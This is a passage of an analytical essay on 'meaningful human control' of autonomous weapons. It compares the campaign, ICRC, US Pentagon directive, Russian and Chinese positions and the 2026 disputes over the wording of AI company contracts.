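The third element concerns time. The commander must act while the information is still accurate, so an image from two minutes before the launch is much more useful than one from that morning. Nobody can call the SMArt 155 back, and only its short search compensates for this. The requirement is looser for faster systems because, according to Roff and Moyes, "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human". A weapon with an automatic cut-out could therefore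 meet this requirement even if no person could stop it.

Finally, the investigator would look for the person who connected the information to the weapon and who would face consequences for a mistake. This would usually be the commander, but if an analyst had mislabelled the image, responsibility would extend to the analyst and the organisation that produced the intelligence. Roff and Moyes treat weapons as tools, not legal agents. Their paper mentions Roff's comparison of advanced autonomous weapons with the marine mammals that navies use to detect divers and mines. A handler who fails to train an animal properly may be guilty of dereliction of duty, and so might a commander who fails to prepare a weapon.

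The use of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, in Afghanistan shows how much the answers depend on the place. The missile compares radar returns with a stored target signature and searches until it finds a match or destroys itself. Article 36 cites a finding by the Peace Research Institute Oslo that Brimstone's ability to select targets by itself was "ill-suited to contemporary operations", especially in Afghanistan. The rules of engagement there required a person to monitor each engagement until impact, and the forces added ways for people to oversee the final choice of target. The search function was no less accurate than before, but it had been designed for easily recognised targets, and in Afghanistan there were too many other things it could hit.

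All four elements apply to a single attack. Roff and Moyes place the attack at the tactical level, so a general who approves a whole operation does not thereby control the strikes within it. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new order and a new legal judgement. But the law does not fix the size of an attack, which may include several strikes on several objects. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles of a group. One decision may be enough if the vehicles are in a limited area that the commander knows. As they spread out, the commander knows less about the surroundings of each one, and it is not clear when a single attack has become several. An army could describe a day of hunting targets across a province as one attack and claim to have controlled it with one decision. Both papers present the requirement of control as a defence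 against stretching the definition of an attack in this way, but it can only work if states first agree on the limits of an attack.

### From control to prohibition

The argument from the phrase to a ban has four steps:

1. People must judge whether each attack is lawful.
2. They can do so only if they can foresee and limit what the weapon will strike.
3. Some weapons make this impossible in any circumstances.
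4. Nobody can use those weapons lawfully, so states should prohibit them.

The first two steps are disputed. If the law requires only that attacks comply with it, as Trabucco argues, a sufficiently accurate machine could comply without a person judging each strike. Article 36 answers that machines do not apply legal rules. They carry out processes whose results a commander has tried to anticipate, and a commander who leaves the legal judgement to the programming gives up the case-by-case assessment that the law requires. In 2013 Article 36 had also argued that proportionality calls for a moral judgement, because no formula determines when civilian harm is excessive. It added that the law draws its authority from people who could break it and repeatedly choose not to, and that hardly anyone would want to deploy a machine with that freedom. The 2013 argument is a good reason to keep people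 responsible for legal judgements, but a weaker one to require a new judgement just before every strike. Article 36 accepts that existing law does not straightforwardly impose very narrow limits on autonomous weapons.

The scope of the ban depends on the third step. Stop Killer Robots gives as examples weapons whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, and weapons that could change their type of target, or the time and place of their mission, without human approval. The ICRC is concerned about opaque systems, especially those in which machine learning keeps changing how the weapon works after activation. It argues that the loss of control over such a weapon's effects potentially makes the weapon indiscriminate by nature, and the law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. Campaigners hardly need the phrase in these cases, because the older rule still binds governments that dislike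 the word "meaningful".

The UNIDIR paper of 2014 records that ICRAC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cited the difficulty, or impossibility, of establishing meaningful human control as one reason to ban autonomous weapons. This would justify a complete ban only if no autonomous weapon could be controlled, and a ship's gun that fires at missiles over an empty sea is a counterexample. The coalition later called for a treaty to "prohibit fully autonomous weapons and retain meaningful human control" (Stop Killer Robots, 2020). It counted only weapons without such control as fully autonomous, which avoided the problem because a duty to retain control would then entail the ban.

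Which weapons the phrase rules out also depends on what people have to control. Human Rights Watch (2016) understood it as control over the selection and engagement of targets. Read strictly, this would rule out the SMArt 155, whose sensors make the final selection. If it is enough for a commander to control the selection indirectly, by choosing the area, time and target profile, the munition may be acceptable, and a treaty would need to set limits on those choices.

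### From control to limits on use

Campaigners arguing for regulation accept that people must be able to foresee and limit what a weapon will strike, but they point out that many weapons allow this only in some conditions. They want states to restrict such weapons to those conditions. Their central point, as Article 36 put it, is that in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer time of operation mean less control.

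A rough calculation shows how quickly control can be lost. Suppose that lorries whose engines resemble those of armoured vehicles drive into each square kilometre of a battlefield at an average rate of one every two hours. The number that will arrive after the commander's last look at the area is then

expected arrivals = arrivals per square kilometre per hour × area × duration.

For a munition that searches one square kilometre for one minute, this gives 0.5 × 1 × 1/60, or about one chance in 120 that a lorry turns up. For a loitering weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours, it gives 0.5 × 100 × 6, or 300 lorries. Even if the sensors are identical, only the first commander can reasonably rely on what they saw before the launch.

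Campaigners' proposed limits reduce different parts of this risk. Limits on area and duration reduce the number of arrivals, and confining the weapon to places without civilians brings the rate of arrivals close to zero. Limits on targets reduce the share of civilian objects that the weapon could mistake for military ones, and limits on scale cap the number of mistakes it can make before somebody notices. Real traffic is less regular than this, and Article 36 points out that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land. A single maximum in square kilometres would therefore be too strict in some places and too lax in others. But if a treaty requires limits on area and duration without giving figures, commanders will have to set the figures themselves.

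Limits on targets are easier to write down. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) uses the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers to defend limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries the soldiers but not after it returns to civilian service, when a weapon activated earlier might still strike it. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between activation and strike. The drawback for armed forces is that they could not send an autonomous weapon against a requisitioned lorry, even while it was full of ammunition.

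### The two-tier approach

The two arguments complement each other, because a weapon that nobody can control under any conditions should be prohibited and the others need limits. The ICRC adopted this structure in May 2021, when its president, Peter Maurer, presented its recommendations to diplomats. Article 36 welcomed both the structure and the call for new law in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. Stop Killer Robots' November 2021 guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots*, also combined prohibitions with a general obligation to keep meaningful human control.

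| Part of the proposed treaty | Stop Killer Robots | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | A duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force | Control as a guiding principle, not necessarily an explicit duty |
| Ban based on control | Systems that do not allow meaningful human control | Systems whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain |
| Ban based on the target | Systems that target people | Systems designed or used to target people |
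| Rules for all other systems | Positive obligations to ensure meaningful human control | Limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, with supervision and a way to intervene and deactivate |

The first row shows that the two organisations do not need to use the same words. In its March 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC wrote that the principle of control should guide the drafting and interpretation of a treaty "even if 'human control' is not explicitly included as a requirement". The ICRC could therefore do without the phrase if the treaty contained the right limits. Unlike the imaginary states A, B and C, which used the same phrase but agreed on little of its content, the ICRC and the coalition agree on most of the content and could accept different wording.

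The coalition and the ICRC still differ on some points of substance. An anti-vehicle mine without a self-destruct mechanism works in a simple and well-understood way, but nobody can limit how long it stays active. It seems to fall under the coalition's proposed prohibition, whereas the ICRC could regulate it by limiting its duration and requiring it to neutralise itself. The coalition also asks more of the phrase than compliance with existing law. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warned that talks increasingly focused on legal compliance risked playing down the broader importance of meaningful human control. In a statement to the expert group that March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with such control, and that users' functional understanding of a weapon is key to it.

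The two-tier approach also made the campaign easier to present to armed forces. In an August advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) says that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons", and promises developers clearer rules and fewer costly redesigns. A navy can support such a treaty and keep the automatic mode of its close-in guns, which a ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself would prohibit.

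### Why a ban on targeting people needs another premise

The ban on weapons that target people is harder to justify by the need for human control. Suppose an army fences off a strip of land, checks that no civilian is inside and switches on an automatic gun that will fire at anyone who enters during the next ten minutes. The gun works predictably. An operator can see the entire strip, knows what the gun will do, can stop it if somebody surrenders, and will answer for any mistake. This attack meets Roff and Moyes's four elements about as well as any attack could, so states would have no reason to prohibit the gun if control were all that mattered.

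Stop Killer Robots' treaty proposal would prohibit systems that target people "even when used with human control", on the grounds that processing people through sensors reduces them to objects. The campaign's *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) states that it is morally unacceptable to let sensors and software determine who lives and who dies, and presents legal and practical concerns as additional to this "fundamental moral objection". This separate ban was a later addition to the campaign's case. Article 36's paper of April 2013 did not propose one, but Article 36 (2019) argued for it, citing ethical considerations and growing concern about algorithmic bias.

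The premise is open to two objections. First, someone who judges weapons by their results will ask why an automatic gun should be illegal if it kills fewer bystanders than frightened soldiers would. A defender of the ban has to answer that being killed by a machine wrongs the victim however accurate the machine is, and more evidence will not persuade people who do not share that view. Second, a weapon that recognises and destroys tanks also kills crew members whom no human has individually chosen, yet the two-tier approach would allow it. Campaigners can reply that the weapon's sensors classify a vehicle rather than a human being. That reply fits the complaint about reducing people to data, but it fits less well with the broader claim that machines should not determine who dies.

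The ICRC has given both ethical and legal reasons. According to an ICRC transcript, Maurer based the proposed ban on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" and on the protection humanitarian law gives to civilians and to combatants who can no longer fight. The August 2026 working paper relies mainly on risk. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations, since a person may be a civilian, wounded or surrendering. It adds that police might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups, criminals or terrorists might acquire them.

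These reasons justify great caution, and perhaps a precautionary ban, since a rule with exceptions for fenced-off strips would be easy to abuse. But they depend on predictions about sensors, police forces and smugglers. The ICRC's proposed text would prohibit such weapons "in all circumstances", including those in which the predictions prove wrong. If sensors could reliably detect surrender and states could stop the weapons from spreading, a precautionary ban might have to be reconsidered, but the ethical premise would still support a ban. In its longer position paper on humanitarian law, the ICRC distinguishes the two kinds of reasons, saying that states must address ethical concerns as well as meet legal requirements.

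In August 2026, the draft text in Geneva contained no such ban. Both organisations asked for one, but were willing to start treaty negotiations from the draft as it stood. After the Review Conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Less than two weeks later, on 3 December, the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). Its summary begins with the ethical premise that machines should not decide who lives or dies, then turns to the urgent need for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

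### The landmine template

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with the earlier, successful ones against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. They argued that its strategy was unlikely to work because campaigners had modelled it on those campaigns instead of tailoring it to autonomous weapons. They recommended changing the forum, the substance of the case and the design of the proposed rules.

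Autonomous weapons differ considerably from landmines. An anti-personnel mine is a physical object with one purpose, so a treaty can define it and require states to count and destroy their stocks. Autonomy is a function that a naval gun may have in one mode and lack in another, and a software update may add it to a weapon that states have already inspected. Campaigners against mines also had photographs of victims as evidence of harm, while campaigners against autonomous weapons could not yet offer similar evidence because the weapons were largely still in development.

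One reply is that a duty to keep control is a better frame than a ban on a category of weapon, because the duty applies to a gun before and after a software update, and to Brimstone in an open desert as well as in a crowded valley. Article 36 had used this frame from the beginning. In its 2013 paper, it placed the ban within a broader argument for "a positive obligation in international law" to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Rosert and Sauer's criticism therefore applies better to the campaign's name and its early demand for a ban than to the phrase.

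Requiring meaningful human control gives up some of the landmine campaign's strengths. Article 36 expected a ban to stigmatise autonomous weapons and so discourage even states that stayed outside the treaty. Insufficient control is harder to stigmatise because it has no recognisable form and may be visible only in a commander's training record or the age of a photograph. It is also harder to detect, because an inspector who can find a hidden stockpile of mines cannot tell from a drone in a hangar whether its users will understand the place where they send it.

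Campaigners still use the landmine ban as a model where it fits best, in arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC still cites how states moved from restricting anti-personnel mines to prohibiting them completely. Its working paper proposes banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. Whether a weapon is built to recognise people depends at least partly on its design, so states could define and prohibit such weapons much as they did mines. However, a soldier might load a new target profile into a permitted weapon in a few minutes, which nobody could do with a mine.

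## The United States and the rival wording of "human judgment"

The United States had its own standard before Article 36 published its phrase. In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose Pentagon office later rewrote the directive calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Pentagon kept this wording when it revised the directive in January 2023, and American diplomats have argued in Geneva against a standard based on "human control".

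### What the directive requires

The revised text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, but leaves out mines. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The standard of human judgment applies to both.

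The directive does not define "appropriate levels", but its other rules give some idea of what the Pentagon means. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. Its display must show trained operators which actions they need to take and which the system will take. The armed services must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and certify that its operators know how to use it. These rules help people to make a judgement, but none requires a new judgement before every strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The standard does not require manual control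 or a human in the loop.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. At the first stage, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps the weapon within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review. At the second stage, the officials check that tests and training have borne out the plans. A substantially different algorithm, mission, environment or set of targets requires a new review. On paper, this includes a soldier loading a new target profile into an approved weapon, but the review depends on somebody noticing the difference and considering it substantial.

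Three kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "materiel" targets (equipment, not people); and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. An autonomous weapon that attacks people therefore falls under the review, although the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

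The directive does not forbid any type of weapon. According to an article in Lawfare, many people inside and outside the department wrongly believe that it does. The former official writing in War on the Rocks recalls that many colleagues thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups seemed to suspect the Pentagon of secretly stockpiling them. If the reviewers are satisfied, they can approve an autonomous weapon that targets people, which the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would ban.

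Outsiders can say little about how strict the reviewers are. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive. Congress, however, requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to report to them every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

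On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the 2023 text within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published replacement, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy.

### The case against "human control"

In September 2020 the American delegation told the expert group that it saw no need for a new treaty. It argued in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) that existing humanitarian law already provided "a robust and coherent framework", and that technology might soon make any codified conclusions obsolete. Supporters of "meaningful human control" also cited changing technology, but as a reason to write an open term into law. Instead of a treaty, the delegation proposed a list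 of good practices: a clear chain of command, military discipline, rigorous testing and training, written procedures, and legal reviews of weapons. These practices concern how commanders come to understand a weapon and answer for its use, and set no minimum degree of control.

The delegation attacked the wording more directly at an online consultation on 28 May 2025. The chair of the expert group had by then proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise. According to *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025), the United States objected that no treaty or customary law contained such a requirement, and that states interpreted human control and related terms differently. It also opposed combining judgement and control "in a single package", because this would leave even more room for different readings. It wanted the group to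 spell out existing legal duties and specific measures for carrying them out.

The legal objection is correct about current law. Australia, which accepted the chair's term as a compromise, agreed that human control was not a separate legal requirement, and Britain made a similar concession. Austria replied that the idea was close to the existing duty to take precautions in attack, and that states had made new law for new problems before, as with cluster munitions. The American argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who claims that human control already binds all states, but it is no reason not to make it binding.

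The discussion that day supported the second objection. South Africa took "control" to mean direct engagement with the weapon during targeting, and "judgement" to mean the higher-level decision to authorise its use. Australia counted design and testing as control. Germany thought control included an element of judgement. South Korea wanted new rules but shared the American concern, and asked for a footnote or a one-page explanation if the term stayed. Separating the two words would not have removed these differences, because delegations already disagreed about what "control" alone meant.

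Article 36 answered that the term was only an "overarching shorthand" for more specific obligations, which the draft text then set out. The United States thought that a shorthand would confuse matters. On this point it was close to the ICRC, which could also do without the phrase if a treaty contained the right limits. But the ICRC wants states to adopt those limits as new law, whereas the United States presents its measures as ways to implement existing law.

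The United States also argues that technology can make attacks more lawful. In its 2020 statement it stressed the technology's humanitarian benefits, and in 2025 its delegation called control of a weapon one way, but not the only way, to comply with the law. More control may therefore sometimes mean less accuracy, as when a hurried operator overrides a sensor that had correctly identified the target. Crootof makes the same point by comparing the bomber with the guided munition. This is a good argument against requiring as much control as possible, but a weaker one against limits on area and duration, which do not require anyone to steer the weapon. The ICRC told the consultation that people need to control a weapon's effects, and that this does not require direct physical control at all times.

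These objections rest on the idea that a weapon should do what its commander wants. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to civilians. A weapon that operates alone for an hour and destroys exactly what its commander intended meets this standard, while one that an operator steers into the wrong building does not. Intentions can be very broad, however. A commander who wants to destroy every tank in a province may succeed while knowing almost nothing about each tank's surroundings. The law of war still applies, but the commander's intention does little to show whether anyone was in a position to comply with that law.

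### Is "appropriate" any clearer than "meaningful"?

Critics have long complained that the American standard is vague too. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify the directive, and the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon had again failed to explain "appropriate levels". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) recounts that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the standard as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. In 2025 the American delegation criticised an approach to human control that "varies in its implementation depending on the state and its policies", although much the same is true of the American standard.

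An American official could reply that the directive is an instruction within one organisation. If two officers disagree about what is appropriate, a superior can decide, whereas states that disagree about a treaty have no common superior. The distinction is fair, but it means the American phrase would lose its main advantage if states copied it into an international text.

"Appropriate" and "meaningful" differ slightly in meaning. "Appropriate" sets no lower limit, so an official could argue that hardly any human judgment is appropriate when a ship's gun has seconds to stop a missile. "Meaningful" implies a minimum in all circumstances, although states have never agreed on what it is.

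Tan gives an example where this matters. A brigade launches a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now search for them one by one.

At launch the swarm might count as semi-autonomous, and so need no senior review, because an operator had selected a specific group of targets. Under the directive, a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is not a specific group, so if the drones start to hunt for tanks in general, they are selecting targets themselves. But Tan points out that the Pentagon has not explained how tightly a group must be bounded, so the status of tanks that have left a formation is uncertain. Those tanks may also be hard to find again. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could be up to 10 kilometres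 away after twenty minutes, somewhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres that may contain other vehicles.

An American officer applying the directive would start with what the commander intended. If the commander meant to attack the tank formation only in its original position, the swarm has to break off or request further input. If the commander meant to attack those tanks wherever they went within a set area during the next half hour, and the Pentagon had approved the swarm for such a task, the officer could find the level of judgement appropriate.

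A campaigner who applies Roff and Moyes's four elements would ask what the commander knew about the places where the tanks are now, and whether strikes several kilometres apart still belong to one attack. Human Rights Watch told the May 2025 consultation that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before". The campaigner would probably want a new order. As long as the radio link works, the swarm can send an image and wait for an answer, which should satisfy both the campaigner and the officer. If the enemy has jammed the link, the officer could let a swarm with broad instructions continue, but the campaigner would want it to stop. Jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomy.

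Neither phrase specifies how much human involvement is enough, but they leave the decision to different people. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves it to the Pentagon, whose senior officials approve the weapon and whose commanders set its task. Campaigners wanted states to decide together what "meaningful human control" requires, and until they do, each government decides for itself. The American phrase is no more precise, but the Pentagon can apply it, although it is then judging its own weapons. Even with the Pentagon applying it, Tan considers it unclear whether the commander who approved a swarm's original target would be responsible if the swarm's later actions broke the law.

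### Horowitz and Scharre's three conditions

In 2015 two American scholars, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, tried to define meaningful human control in terms that armed forces could accept. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to the introduction to his *Noteworthy* (2023), a commentary on the revised text. The two summarised their work for CNAS in Just Security, an online forum on law and security. They warned that the undefined phrase could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", or lead to bad policy if it entered international discussions.

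Horowitz and Scharre found three worries among advocates of the phrase. Advocates feared that nobody would be accountable for a weapon's actions, that people would hand over moral responsibility for killing, and that weapons would get out of control. Horowitz and Scharre then looked at how armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot, for example, may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy beyond visual range. All the pilot's information comes from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile to its target. They held that the pilot still has meaningful human control, and that any definition that excluded large numbers of long-accepted weapons would miss what is new about autonomy.

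The result was the three-part CNAS definition that Crootof later examined. Most of it is already in the directive, which also calls for informed decisions, realistic tests and certified training. An armed force that follows the directive could probably adopt meaningful human control, as defined here, without changing much. The definition's main addition is that operators must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. In the case of the scattered tanks, this requirement would at least draw attention to the age of the reconnaissance picture.

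However, this method requires a definition to approve weapons that have caused little controversy, so the definition cannot reveal that one of them deserved more. Sensor-fused munitions were such weapons, and Article 36 complained that nobody had published which civilian vehicles matched their target profiles. Horowitz and Scharre also left open whether meaningful human control was a new principle or just a way to ensure compliance with existing law. Austria and the United States were still arguing about that ten years later.

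### Contract wording in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which by then also called itself the Department of War, argued with AI companies about similar language. According to the Congressional Research Service, it reportedly asked them to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

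In its statement, Anthropic described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. The company accepted that such weapons might be critical for national defence, but held that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. Unlike Stop Killer Robots, it did not argue that machines must never make these decisions, and a sufficiently reliable model would meet its objection. Its definition also seems narrower than the directive's, which counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can intervene. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Amodei (2026) announced in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company would challenge the designation in court.

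OpenAI published part of its contract with the Pentagon in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The contract allows all lawful uses, but the department may not let the AI system independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires ...". The effect of this clause depends on what those rules require. American diplomats had denied in Geneva that international law requires human control, and the directive's general standard is human judgment, which does not mean manual control. The directive mentions "operator control" over the choice of targets only when defining semi-autonomous weapons. Read literally, the clause may therefore rule out very little. If "human control" loosely means "human judgment", the clause adds nothing to existing Pentagon policy.

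The contract also cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether such a reference preserves the old rules if the government changes them. The date appears in the sentence about testing and verification, but the sentence about human control refers to department policy without a date. A new directive could therefore change what OpenAI's restriction covers without any change to the contract.

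The White House's June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend without official knowledge and approval. It calls for AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it says the updated directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Anthropic had tried to set a limit from outside that chain, but the memorandum leaves the decision to those within it.

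Some senators wanted Congress to have a say. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility. The bill also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. The Pentagon would find a statute harder to rewrite than its own directive, but senators who want more autonomous weapons could evidently support this wording as easily as those who want stricter limits.

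## States that endorse human control and resist a treaty

American diplomats object to "human control" as a standard. Russia, China, Britain and Australia all endorse it in some form, but none of them was among the 42 states ready to negotiate in September 2025, which *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) lists in full. India and Israel were not on the list either. Governments that accept the norm keep their freedom of action mainly by leaving the form of control to each state, defining the prohibited weapons narrowly, spreading control over a weapon's whole life, or declaring existing law sufficient.

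### Russia: each state chooses the form

In a September 2026 statement, Russia endorsed human control but refused new restrictions and left the "forms and methods" of control to states. The United Nations transcript was produced by speech recognition and is not an official record, so it is more reliable for Russia's argument than for its exact words.

The argument is worth considering because control can't work the same way on a submarine, in an air-defence battery and in an infantry platoon, and the people who run them know best what works. Humanitarian law already applies to every weapon they use. Russia particularly objected to "preventive" rules, which states would adopt before anyone had shown that existing law fails. It also told the meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and a premature rule might prevent that.

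But this reasoning treats the method and the amount of control as one question. A treaty could require that somebody be able to stop every attack, but let each state choose between a radio link and an operator at a console. Russia's formula leaves the amount open as well. In the worked example of states A, B and C, an undefined phrase at least let A accuse C of a breach over an attack that scored 3. If the text also lets each state decide the form of control, C can reply that A agreed to let C decide.

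Russia also faces a version of the dilemma that Article 36 put to British ministers in 2013. If armed forces need human control to comply with the law, then the law in practice already requires some control, and Russia should be able to say how much. If they don't need it, Russia has endorsed human control only as good practice.

Russia wants the talks to stay in the CCW, and told the September meeting that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia (2018) had praised the Convention for striking a "reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defense interests". A good reason for this preference is that a treaty without the states that build the weapons might change little on the battlefield. The CCW also suits Russia because the consensus rule gives it a veto. In September Russia asked for a new mandate that would keep the expert group as a forum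 for discussions.

### China: a ban with five conditions

*China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) recounts that a Chinese paper of December 2016 supported a binding protocol on the use of such weapons. China's position paper of April 2018, often said to have backed a ban, did not repeat this support and described the weapons so narrowly that few would qualify. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wished to negotiate a ban on the use of "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". It told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that the ban should not extend to development or production. On the same day as the announcement, Kania notes, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

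A ban on use alone is not absurd. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and several states kept stocks to deter others from breaking it. The narrow description is a bigger problem. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats it, listing five characteristics of "unacceptable" weapons:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
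2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while the weapon carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

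The paper suggests that states could prohibit systems with "all of the five characteristics". The table illustrates what this would cover by comparing two versions of a hypothetical loitering munition with an old-fashioned anti-personnel mine. A soldier launches the munition with the target profile of an armoured vehicle, and it searches for up to six hours and destroys itself if it finds nothing. An operator can call off one version by radio, while the other has no radio link. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2023) write that armed forces reportedly already use loitering munitions that could qualify as autonomous weapons.

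| Condition | Munition with a radio link | Munition without a link | Anti-personnel mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Met | Met | Met |
| Autonomy | Not met: the operator can intervene | Arguable: met if the task begins at launch, but not if it includes choosing the target profile | Met once soldiers have laid it |
| Impossibility of termination | Not met | Arguable: nobody can call it back, but it destroys itself after six hours | Met if it has no self-destruct mechanism |
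| Indiscriminate killing | Not met: it looks for one type of target | Not met | Met: it explodes under anyone |
| Evolution | Not met: its software is fixed | Not met | Not met |

The munition with a link meets one condition, and the one without meets at most three. Even the mine, which most states have banned outright, doesn't meet all the conditions, because it doesn't learn.

Indiscriminate killing is the hardest condition for a real weapon to meet. A munition that mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle kills the wrong people, but it is still designed to attack a particular kind of target. A weapon that killed regardless of target would already be unlawful as indiscriminate by nature. China's ban would therefore cover only some of the weapons that the law already prohibits.

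China's proposal would prohibit only weapons that have all five characteristics. Five yes-or-no characteristics can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so the ban would cover one combination. If lethality plus any one of the other four were enough, it would cover 15. These figures don't count real weapons, but they show how easily a developer could escape the ban by changing a single feature. Kania gives the example of a failsafe that shuts the system down after a malfunction.

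The 2022 paper says that people must always keep "acceptable" weapons under control and be able to suspend them at any time. The loitering munition without a link is neither unacceptable, because it lacks at least two of the five characteristics, nor acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. Nobody could suspend the SMArt 155 after launch either. If China applied the description of acceptable weapons literally, it would ask for more than many supporters of a treaty do. But the paper uses the same technique as Russia and lets countries choose their own measures "based on their own national situation". Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), reads the proposal as permitting any weapon that lacks at least one of the five characteristics, provided there is "appropriate" human involvement.

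Chinese diplomats reject the charge that their position is too narrow. Qiao-Franco and Bode interviewed members of the delegation for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023). According to a passage quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the delegates thought that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in countries like the United States. On this view, China wants to prohibit the worst weapons before anyone depends on them, and its paper cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as the model. China also says that autonomy in one part of an operation, such as reconnaissance, need not harm civilians, and that broad restrictions could weaken legitimate defence.

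This is a reasonable case for starting with a small protocol, but not for these five conditions. A weapon without human oversight could still search for one type of target and run on fixed software, so the ban would miss the weapons the delegates said they feared. The laser protocol sets a much simpler test, whether a laser is designed to blind, and somebody might build a weapon that meets it.

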